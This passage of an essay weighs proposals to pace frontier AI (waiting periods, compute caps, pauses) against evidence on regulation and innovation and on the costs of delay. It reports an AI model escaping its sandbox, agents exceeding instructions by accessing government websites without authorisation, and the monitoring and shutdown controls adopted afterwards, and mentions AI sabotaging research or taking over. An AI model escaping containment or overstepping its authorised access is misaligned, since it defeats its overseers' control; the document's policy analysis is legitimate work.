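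Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal use as well, through a well-defined administrative process that would prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of assessing these risks is so immature. He supports the power anyway, because he trusts the companies even less to weigh risks to the public against benefits to themselves. Nobody can say in advance how much delay this power or Amodei's capability thresholds would cause, because neither sets a fixed length. The delay could range from none, for a model that passed at once, to an indefinite wait for one that kept failing.

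### When a company stops training

OpenAI has stopped frontier training twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company did so in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and that the company also shifted resources towards safety. Axios described this as a two-week pause in some of the company's reinforcement learning. OpenAI stopped again after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the second pause in three months. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1 and covered both the training and evaluation of its most capable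 models.

The pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and OpenAI has since changed how it trains. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that frontier training now runs without an internet connection. A job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can cut off the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order. These safeguards remain in place now that training has resumed.

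Anthropic's postponement of pretraining is longer in calendar time, at least six weeks, and the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. It used the time to move technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. Parekh reports that dozens had already moved and over 100 more are following, including several of the most senior. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

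Yet Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Pretraining is one step in making a model, and Anthropic did not stop the research that feeds into it, so a run that starts in January should benefit from better methods than it would have had in November. Moving more than a hundred people away from capability work may well have slowed the company more than postponing the run did.

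### Waiting periods

A waiting period stops a company's researchers from using its newest model to build a better one until the period ends. The company may still sell and examine the model, and Anthropic's version also allows its use for safety and security work. Outsiders learn almost nothing from the wait itself, but evaluators get some time with the new model before researchers use it to develop the next one.

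Amodei proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. He describes it as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Anthropic's own 14-day wait is an experiment, which the company may extend. Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

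Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate how much a waiting period would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI). They use the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff, the period in which AI systems take over AI research and improve rapidly. The model centers on the feedback loop of recursive self-improvement. In the model, requiring a company to wait 60 days before using each new AI model for research weakens this loop and delays superintelligence by 126 days compared with no waiting period. A 14-day wait delays it by 37 days.

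The delay is this short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt for how research labour and computing power combine:

*research speed* is proportional to *labour*^0.55 × *research compute*^0.45

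Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers. With the old model they do the work of 2,000 unaided people, and with the new one they would do the work of 2,200. Computing power is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. During the wait, the company's speed as a share of what the new model would allow is

(2,000 / 2,200)^0.55 ≈ 0.95

Research continues at 95% of full speed. After 60 days the company has done 57 days' worth of work, which leaves it three days behind. A 14-day wait would leave it less than one day behind.

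A wait causes more delay when each model is much better than the last. If the new model would let those 1,000 researchers do the work of 6,000, keeping the old one would hold them to about 55% of full speed, and a 60-day wait would set them back 27 days. A company loses time this way with every new generation, and it loses most when progress is fastest. These losses add up, so a 60-day wait for each generation can delay superintelligence by 126 days.

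Häggström made a simpler calculation, assuming that research stops completely during each wait. If six generations separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point of no return, six waits of 14 days add 84 days. He considered even that hopelessly inadequate, and Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half of it.

Lifland estimated the effect on two earlier milestones. His longer wait is 60 to 90 days, and theirs is 60.

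| What arrives later | With a 14-day wait | With the longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | about 2 weeks | about 2 months |
| AI that automates nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days |

The two sets of estimates are consistent, but both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions. He assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement to a model, which he acknowledges is generous. A company would lose even less time if it could treat a series of small updates as part of the existing model.

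The modelling also starts from a forecast of very fast progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that is superhuman at AI research to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They brought this forecast forward after METR published its findings on Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that they infer too much from those findings. METR studied the automation of AI research, and its report has no evidence on how quickly that automation would lead to superintelligence. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer mostly doubt that this step would be quick, because AI may need data from other fields that companies can collect only slowly.

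Assumptions about how quickly AI's judgement improves can change the dates by more than any of these waiting periods would. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the model in which AI improves only slowly at judging whether a gain on some measure is a gain in what researchers really want. In that variant, AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 when this judgement improves as quickly as in the AI Futures model.

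Such changes affect the length of the delay as well as the dates. If AI helps researchers less than the model assumes, taking away the newest version slows them less. The AI Futures Project considers this an attraction of such rules, because people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly should expect the rules to have little effect. That seems right, and it makes a waiting period unusually easy to defend to a sceptic. But a legislature that passed one to gain time could not know how much time it would gain.

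Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hoped for in September, and their figures imply a large shortfall. But Amodei gives 60 to 90 days only as an opening figure, and he mainly wants the wait to stop automated research from accelerating out of control. A rule could help with that even if it delayed superintelligence by only a few months.

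### Older models, fewer chips

The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule for research models applies the same idea on a larger scale. Models could improve a lot in nine months, and the company would have to work with the older ones. If the newest models tripled what researchers could do, the formula above would again give about 55% of full speed, this time for as long as the rule lasted. The rule would also delay the point at which an AI system is capable enough to sabotage research or to train its successor to share its goals.

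To enforce it, auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether that counted as AI research. The group would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. Auditors would also learn a good deal about how far a company had automated its research, which is probably the most important thing for the public to know about the company.

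Limits on computing power slow a company from the first day. The AI Futures Project suggests that a company use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since much research is both. The group would therefore make the company publish the code and results of all work done with the safety share, apart from a few approved exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its models would then be giving its competitors research it had paid for.

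The group admits that publication might lead a company to keep its best methods out of its safety experiments to avoid revealing them, making the experiments less relevant to its real models. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and raise the share once the arrangement worked.

A later proposal from the same group simplifies the limit. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of computing power that goes into capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", their term for runaway self-improvement, by a year. In their illustration, a company under no restriction spends 64% on such research. If it kept the same researchers and the same AI help, the formula gives

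(15 / 64)^0.45 ≈ 0.52

so research would run at about half speed. Work that would have taken a year would take nearly two, which fits their estimate reasonably well. The real effect might be larger, because the AI systems that assist the researchers need chips too.

Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic also supports this kind of rule. He points out that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. Once he allows for that, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to below half. If he is right, a cap on computing power would slow a company more than METR's figures imply, and a waiting period would slow it less.

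Dean and Larsen propose that each company publish how it divides its computing power. The company would log every job and sort the jobs by purpose, and an independent auditor would verify the result. The online edition of the proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), suggests publishing every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company says are not capability research. During the autumn assessment, Anthropic called off METR's check of how it divides its computing power. The disclosure would not slow anything by itself, but it would give outsiders the figure that almost every other pacing rule depends on.

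A company under a real cap would have strong reasons to cheat, for example by mislabelling capability research or doing it on somebody else's computers. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not withstand that pressure. They think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with further measures. If that means percentage points of a company's total computing power, a company that reports using 15% for capability research might really be using 21%.

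In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) judge caps about as good as lags or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag does more over the longer term. They would ideally have both, but the difference is small enough that they would back whichever was clearly easier to pass.

California's SB 27, introduced on December 8, 2026, would adopt both from April 1, 2027. It would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers spend on frontier research, and would bar them from using a new model in that research for a set period. The bill does not yet specify the share or the period. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support it and think it might, quite optimistically, delay frontier AI by a year or so. They also found a serious loophole. The limits exempt models trained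 with fewer than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and methods are improving so quickly that a new model below that threshold may already beat the older, larger ones that companies would otherwise have to use. Companies would also not need independent verification of their figures until October 2028, eighteen months after the limits take effect.

### Risk caps and full pauses

If a government could run it well, the AI Futures Project would prefer a rule that limits the danger directly. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over some coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. The company would have to keep that chance below a ceiling, perhaps 1% a month. The rule would not require any particular kind of work to stop, so a company might retire a suspect model, or switch to safer but less efficient methods, and otherwise continue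 at full speed.

The 1% monthly ceiling is loose compared with safety limits in other industries. The group notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Its 1% figure assumes three frontier companies and a total takeover risk of around 40%, compared with 75% if nobody slows down. Outsiders would learn more from this rule than from any other if the assessors' estimates were meaningful. Westover doubts that auditors can honestly certify a model as safe, and it is surely harder to tell whether the monthly risk is 0.8% or 1.2%. The delay is just as hard to predict, because it depends on how quickly companies find ways to lower the risk.

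A full pause is easier to specify. The AI Futures Project would impose one by raising the customer minimum to 100%, as a stopgap until better rules are ready. Inspectors would only need to check whether any other work was running. The delay could be somewhat shorter than the pause. A company could generate and store training data in advance, and its engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. Both would help it move faster once the pause ended.

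In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks a pause would be a blunder, because AI progress would have to resume later from a worse position. He is more sympathetic to pacing, in which a government can speed AI up or slow it down according to how well society is coping. But he complains that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice, so opponents can attack measures nobody proposed and supporters can promise benefits no actual mechanism would deliver.

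A single company could also pause on its own terms. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which a leading laboratory stops its frontier training runs and possibly its smaller capability experiments. Its staff move to alignment and product work, so the company keeps operating and selling. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the laboratory resumes training. This limits the company's potential losses, but it also means the pause might gain very little time if nobody followed.

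### Whether a year is enough

The AI Futures Project has a more basic objection to Amodei's plan. Lifland and his colleagues do not believe that researchers are a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from AI systems. They would use an immediate pause to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they had to to stay ahead.

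The group was less united in August. All its members wanted the government to try moderate pacing immediately, but some thought aggressive pacing at that stage would be neutral or only weakly good. Their revised November forecasts help explain the change, since a pause looks more urgent to someone who expects superhuman AI researchers within about a year.

Their objection is strongest against waiting periods. If alignment takes a decade of research, neither 37 nor 126 days will produce a solution. Those days could still be useful for smaller jobs, such as securing a company's systems or training its inspectors, and Lifland himself calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and welcomes it as practice. The objection has much less force against embedded evaluators or published figures on computing power, which cause almost no delay and which nobody defends as a way to gain time. Someone who holds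 the weak version of the claim can ask for those measures without taking a view on how hard alignment is.

Supporters of the strong version have to take a position on how long the delay would be. The AI Futures Project estimates that domestic rules of any kind could delay frontier AI by at most about a year before China caught up. That is the lower end of what Amodei hoped for in September.

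## What earlier regulation did to innovation

No government has applied a pacing rule to frontier AI long enough for anyone to measure its effect, so estimates of the delay still come from modeling. But economists have measured how older rules affected other industries, and opponents of AI regulation often rely on their results. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, draws on such research in its case against state and local AI laws. The best studies compare businesses affected by a rule with similar ones that weren't. There are few of these studies, and they count patents, apps or new drugs, which correspond only loosely to technical progress.

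### A threshold in French labour law

When French firms reach 50 employees, they have to create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Because the burden jumps at that threshold, *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen, 2023) could compare firms just below it with firms of other sizes. The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees.

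Firms of that size might be unusual for some other reason, so the economists ran a second test. Firms normally innovate more when demand for their exports rises, because they have a bigger market. Firms just below the threshold responded much less. They seemed reluctant to grow enough to come under the extra rules.

Aghion and colleagues fitted a growth model to these patterns to estimate the effect on the whole economy. In the model, the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7%, which lowers annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The 5.7% estimate depends on the model being about right, unlike the dip near the threshold, which is an observation.

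Only incremental patents declined. A firm near the threshold has a reason to attempt something big or nothing at all, since a modest success would put it just over the threshold and subject it to all the new duties. But Aghion and colleagues also cite a study of multinationals in which stricter job protection reduced radical innovation and did not affect incremental innovation. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, a review by Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026) for the Brookings Institution, likewise reports that some firms turned from radical to incremental work after the European Union tightened its privacy law. This evidence is too mixed to show whether regulation prevents breakthroughs.

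AI laws have thresholds too, and the French result is a reason to expect companies to stay just below them. I doubt this matters much for the $500 million revenue threshold in the California and New York laws, because few companies would turn down growth to avoid publishing a safety framework. The 10^25-operation threshold in California's SB 27 is more worrying, because a company can choose quite precisely how much computing power it uses to train a model.

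### Apps after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how companies use personal data, took effect on May 25, 2018. Authorities can fine violators up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%. The economists estimate that in the long run this would reduce consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay, by 32%.

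The loss is so large because developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so higher costs deter apps that would have become popular as well as those nobody wanted. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within about a year fell nearly as much as the total number of launches.

One weakness of the study is its lack of a comparison group. The GDPR covers any company that processes EU residents' data, wherever it is based, so hardly any apps were unaffected. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google itself removed many of the missing apps in its first major purge of outdated ones. The number of apps on Google's store fell by 116,654 in a single day, more than a month before the law took effect. Apple had always cleared out old apps, and the total on its store held steady in the spring of 2018 and then fell by about a tenth, much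 as it had been falling before.

The purge probably explains a good part of the missing third. It explains much less of the drop in new apps, since launches on Apple's store also halved. But launches started to fall on both stores before the law took effect, perhaps because developers were anticipating it or because a crowded market was losing its appeal. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers, of whom one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. I think this is good evidence that the law had some effect but weak evidence of its size, particularly as the survey missed developers who had already given up.

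The 32% is also a cost estimate only. It leaves out whatever the public gained in privacy, as the economists acknowledge.

### Fixed costs and very rich companies

Vinals Musquera and Brennen cite a study of 61 countries that found that firms heavily exposed to EU markets lost an average of 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales after the GDPR. Small technology firms lost more, while large IT service providers showed no significant decline. Compliance would produce this pattern if it cost companies of all sizes about the same amount.

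Bradford (2024) writes in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* that America's 500 largest companies reportedly spent an average of $16 million each preparing for the GDPR. That is 3.2% of annual sales for a company with $500 million in revenue, but only 0.03% for one with $50 billion. Frontier developers are short of chips and researchers, and a legal bill of that size takes away very little of either. The GDPR studies are therefore poor evidence that reporting duties or audits would slow frontier AI development.

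Earlier regulations are better evidence about which companies would be left to compete. Bradford, who defends European regulation, concedes that the GDPR may have entrenched the largest technology companies. This should be awkward for supporters of a slowdown, because although fewer challengers would ease the competitive pressure they blame for carelessness, AI would be left in the hands of the few companies whose power they object to.

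Regulation affects large companies differently when its burden grows with the company. In the French model, most of the lost innovation came from firms that had already grown past the threshold, where the rules continued to reduce the return on growing. A cap on research computing is closer to this than to a fixed legal bill, because it takes the same share from every developer, regardless of wealth, and none can buy an exemption. Large companies' easy adjustment to the GDPR therefore does not suggest that they would adjust easily to a computing cap.

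### When suppliers withdraw

AI companies that complied with Amodei's proposed federal law could still be sued for harm. Liability can slow innovation indirectly, as *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found in the market for medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its product. Patients instead sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had the money to pay. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. These large chemical companies earned little of their revenue from implants, and many stopped selling to implant makers.

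Galasso and Luo compared implant patents with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990, after which implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the rest. Patenting by American firms also fell relative to patenting by foreign firms, which could more easily buy polymers abroad. If patients had only lost confidence in implants, foreign firms' patenting should have fallen about as much. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

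This is the most convincing of the studies that found harm, because it has a real comparison group. But the effect doesn't generalise to liability as such, because the harm in implants came from a supplier that could leave the market with little loss. The only two earlier large studies, one of them also by Galasso and Luo, found that more liability was associated with more research spending or more patents, probably because companies worked on safer designs. Galasso and Luo's later *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* found that lawsuits over medical devices reduced the number of new devices in the affected categories without slowing patenting, and that firms responded by developing safer devices.

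Frontier developers are in a similar position to DuPont. Hospitals, banks and start-ups build products on their models, and a developer worried about medical lawsuits could ban medical uses without losing much revenue. Patients would go without those products, while frontier research would continue as before. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where suppliers might withdraw in this way. Such a delay wouldn't help a supporter of the strong version of the argument, because it would give nobody more time to prepare for more capable models. Liability for a disaster caused by the frontier model itself would work differently, because a developer can't escape it by dropping a customer.

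### Approval before sale

Drug regulation is the closest precedent for letting a government block AI models. Before 1962, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had at most 180 days to keep a drug off the market if its maker had not shown it to be safe. Congress amended the law that year, after thalidomide, a drug sold in Europe, caused severe birth defects. The amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, removed the FDA's deadline, and let the agency change or stop clinical trials. The power over trials is roughly comparable to letting a government block a company's internal training as well as its releases.

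Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a single formula that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 amendments, he used data from 1948 to 1962 to fit a model that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted 41 a year after 1962, so he attributed the entire decline to the law.

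Fifteen yearly observations are weak evidence for that conclusion, but Peltzman also made a rough comparison with Britain. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. That is a 54% fall relative to Britain, compared with the 66% fall his model implies. He thought the comparison understated the damage, because British firms that also sold in America had to take the American law into account. Even without adjusting for that, the comparison supports most of the effect he claimed.

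By the mid-1970s critics were calling the slowdown a "drug lag". According to a history published by the Cato Institute, the time needed to develop a drug had risen from a couple of years to most of a decade, and by 1976 the cost had reached an estimated $24 million, 10 to 20 times the level of the early 1960s. These figures did not settle the argument. A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website says the policy community received such studies coldly. Some people thought the FDA approved drugs too readily, and others thought it rejected them too readily. According to the essay, there was no obvious way to decide between these views, partly because the answer depends on how people value different health risks.

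Peltzman estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. His estimate weighs the useful drugs that patients lost against the money they no longer wasted on useless ones. It excludes safety, which he treated in a longer work. An estimate for AI should include safety, because the case for approving models in advance rests mainly on rare disasters.

Counting new products can also mislead. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later paper on the same subject, covers a period after 2017 when generic drugs became easier to bring to market. Prices fell, and the paper's model implies that innovation suffered somewhat, yet consumers were better off overall. It also estimates that faster vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits, which shows how much a regulator's speed can matter when a product is urgently needed.

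The FDA's history is the best evidence here that oversight can seriously slow an industry of established companies. Drug trials take years because researchers have to wait to see how patients respond, and AI tests need not take nearly as long. But Amodei's proposed power to block models has no fixed time limit, like the FDA's power to block drugs after 1962. A legislature that wanted scrutiny without a long delay would have good reason to set a deadline.

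### Europe's technology gap

The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025) reports that in early 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned the European Union that it was "late to the race" in AI because its digital regulations had held back progress. The gap is real. By Bradford's figures, European companies account for less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest digital platforms, and American companies for 73%. Europe also has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity.

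Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, thinks that critics blame the wrong laws. She gives four other causes:

- Europe's digital market remains fragmented, so a company that succeeds in one country can't easily expand across the continent.
- Its capital markets are underdeveloped, which limits how far a young company can grow.
- Its bankruptcy laws punish failure harshly enough to put people off taking risks.
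- It has no active immigration policy for attracting foreign technical talent.

The United States does well on all four. Bradford adds that regulation can encourage innovation. For example, many people credit the 1984 break-up of the telephone monopoly AT&T with helping the internet industry develop.

Some legal scholars think digital rules matter more than she allows. Anupam Chander argues that weak American privacy protection and limited liability for internet companies helped Silicon Valley grow, while Tal Zarsky links Europe's stagnation to its stricter privacy laws. The GDPR came too late to explain why Google and Amazon are American, but Europe had strict privacy rules before it.

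Comparing two economies that differ in so many ways can't show how much each difference contributed. Bradford makes a good case that her four causes matter, but digital rules could also have done some harm. The size of the gap supports her view, though, because a loss like the 5.7% in the French model would barely be noticeable next to a difference of 73% to 4%.

If she is right, the United States could adopt European-style privacy or competition rules without its technology industry coming to resemble Europe's, since it would keep its capital, its single market and its foreign engineers. But the rules she defends have other purposes and may slow companies down only by accident. A computing cap or a long waiting period is meant to slow them down, and she gives no reason to expect it to fail.

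### Products that reached Europe late

Several AI products have reached Europeans months after Americans. Google opened its chatbot Bard to American users in March 2023 and to EU users in July, after Ireland's data protection regulator said the company had not given it enough information about privacy. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back Apple Intelligence features in the EU, citing "regulatory uncertainties" under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. European iPhones got them in the spring of 2025, about five months after American ones. Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe in June 2024, when the Irish regulator asked it to delay training on users' public posts. It launched the assistant there in March 2025.

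The companies' explanations deserve some caution, because a company that dislikes a law benefits from blaming it for a delay, and Apple was openly hostile to the Digital Markets Act. Still, the delays did happen, and they affected European users.

The delays are weak evidence that European rules slowed AI itself. The disputes concerned privacy and competition, and the companies went on developing their models and selling them elsewhere. The delays do show that a large company will sometimes keep a product out of a market of several hundred million people for months when it isn't sure what the rules require.

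### Rules that nobody can predict

Vinals Musquera and Brennen find no general answer to whether regulation helps or hurts innovation. Studies of the GDPR report less venture funding and lower revenue, but also new demand for technology that protects privacy. The evidence on regulatory uncertainty is more consistent. When companies don't know what the rules are or how regulators will apply them, they tend to invest less and wait, especially if they couldn't recover the money later. Small firms suffer most because they have less capacity to adapt.

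The first medical device in a new category spends about a third longer in the American approval process than those that follow, and the delay shrinks when regulators publish objective guidance. Frontier models are often the first of their kind, with abilities that no examiner has assessed before, so their developers could face this extra delay repeatedly.

The finding that uncertainty about policy discourages investment is hard to confirm, because policy often becomes unpredictable during economic or political upheaval, which also discourages investment. The finding also applies most naturally to companies that lose little by waiting. A frontier developer afraid of losing its place to a rival may invest however unclear the law is, and if it expects a limit next year, it may hurry to finish a training run this year.

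SB 27 could test this. Until legislators fill in the bill's missing numbers, developers have to plan around limits they don't know. Setting those numbers early would help companies that intend to comply, and probably wouldn't hurt supporters of a slowdown. Vinals Musquera and Brennen make a similar criticism of the other side. They argue that President Trump's order directing the government to challenge state AI laws may itself discourage innovation, because companies can no longer tell which of those laws will survive.

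## What is lost when better AI arrives later

Studies of older regulations count patents, apps and drugs. Opponents of an AI slowdown care more about what people would have done with better AI if it had come sooner, and about who would still be alive. This loss is *L(d)* in the argument's notation, and the third premise depends on its size. Supporters of pacing don't deny this loss. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei gives the "great benefits to AI" as one reason he doesn't want a pause.

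### Deaths that better AI could prevent

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the daily figure at the centre of his case for building superintelligence fairly soon. If better AI would have saved some of these people, whoever delays it bears some responsibility for their deaths. The investor Marc Andreessen drew this conclusion in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he called such deaths "a form of murder".

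People who want faster AI also speak of an "invisible graveyard", because nobody can name the patients who died because a treatment didn't exist yet. Tristan Harris explains the idea in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, and Harris's mother died of it. He doubts that superintelligence would cure it, but he accepts that if it could, anyone slowing the technology down would be letting people die.

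The usual reply is that medicine is slow, so a few months' delay in AI can't matter much. This is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a new model would eventually lead to treatments that prevent one death in ten, and that these take fifteen years to reach everyone. If the model comes 126 days late, so does each treatment. Over the whole period the world loses 126 days of the full benefit:

*lives lost* = *days of delay* × *deaths per day* × *share of deaths eventually prevented*

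The fifteen years affect when those people die, but not how many die. The loss is smaller only if delaying AI doesn't delay the treatments, or if researchers would have found the same treatments without better AI.

### Growth, science and defence

Lost growth works in a similar way. Suppose better AI would raise economic growth from 5% to 10% a year. If the faster growth starts 126 days late, the economy is about 1.6% smaller than it would have been, and stays about 1.6% smaller for as long as the faster growth lasts.

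*AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends accepting AI's dangers for the sake of prosperity. Earlier generations also lost the world they knew in exchange for material progress, and the post's author is glad they did. But a commenter on the post expects economic growth to exceed 5% a year even if AI stopped improving at 2027 levels, because businesses would still be adapting it to uses such as robotics. On that view, a slowdown would forgo only the growth above 5%. The commenter used to give economic growth a fairly high priority but now gives it much less, because growth above 10% seems almost inevitable to them.

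In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagined AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. If he is right, each day of delay loses nine days of science at the old pace, because scientists do one day's work instead of ten. A 126-day delay would then lose about three years of ordinary science. This is the opponents' strongest figure, but it depends entirely on the tenfold speed-up. With a twofold speed-up, the loss would be 126 days.

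Delay could also leave people less well defended. Bostrom points out that a pause prolongs the world's exposure to dangers from existing AI that more advanced AI might have helped to counter. A model that can find security flaws nobody has noticed for two decades can help the software's owners fix them. Criminals who already have a capable model will keep it even if a law stops companies from training better ones.

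Both attackers and defenders would use a better model, so the net effect on security depends on which side gains more from each new generation. Defenders also have to install a fix after a model finds a flaw. Most of the loss to defenders comes from withholding finished models, and a company can reduce it by giving them early access. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period already exempts security work.

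### Whether a pause would ever end

These losses all assume that AI development resumes after a pause. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a LessWrong post from the day of Amodei's second essay, argues that it might not. In this account, only Moore's law (the long-run fall in the cost of computing) and investment drive AI progress. Moore's law works slowly, while investment works quickly but depends on momentum, the price of debt and market sentiment. A pause would break the momentum and restarting would be hard, so the result would probably be an "AI winter", in which money leaves the field and only Moore's law drives progress. wolajacy thinks that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk, and that there may be no better time than now to try to develop it.

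Bostrom describes how a pause could become permanent even if funding continued. A society could keep postponing a launch, much as someone who has decided to swim may keep putting off getting into cold water. Or the people in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, so that waiting suited them. By the time they were old, others with their own reasons to wait would have replaced them. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement unless a single dominant developer or an international body controlled the timing, which means that pauses strong enough to bind everyone are the most likely to become permanent.

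In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks the chance of a very long stop is low. She compares worrying about one to being on fire and not letting anyone put out the flames, in case you never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will not forget about it.

The recent evidence mostly supports her, though it covers only short interruptions. OpenAI resumed training after both of its pauses in 2026. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, on the day it announced its waiting period and the delay to its next model. They had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before. A six-week postponement evidently didn't frighten investors, but a two-year ban on frontier training would be a far harder test. Funding also returned after the AI winters of the 1970s and the late 1980s, so a permanent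 end to it is unlikely, though a lost decade is quite possible.

A pause can also have a condition for ending it. Under the plan Irving defends, a company would resume training if its rivals didn't pause too. In the meantime, it would still earn revenue and its research teams would stay together.

### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without the operation, the patient might live for some months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation could kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, the patient gets many more years in better health. Similarly, everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes, and superintelligence might cure ageing and disease. Bostrom rejects some critics' comparison of AI development to Russian roulette, because a person who declines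 to play is safe.

He takes a "person-affecting" view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, and has two inputs:

- Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. Life expectancy worldwide is roughly 73, and the median age is a little over 30.
- With it, people would die at the rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At a constant rate of 0.07%, life expectancy is 1 / 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years.

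Let *x* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which gives

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97

A 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people already have. By this measure, the gamble is worth taking at any extinction risk below about 97%.

Bostrom considers the 1,400-year estimate conservative, since superintelligence might also reduce accidents and infections. But the 97% figure depends heavily on that estimate. If superintelligence extended the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk under the same formula would be 33%. With an extension to 45 years, which would still be an extraordinary medical achievement, it would be 11%.

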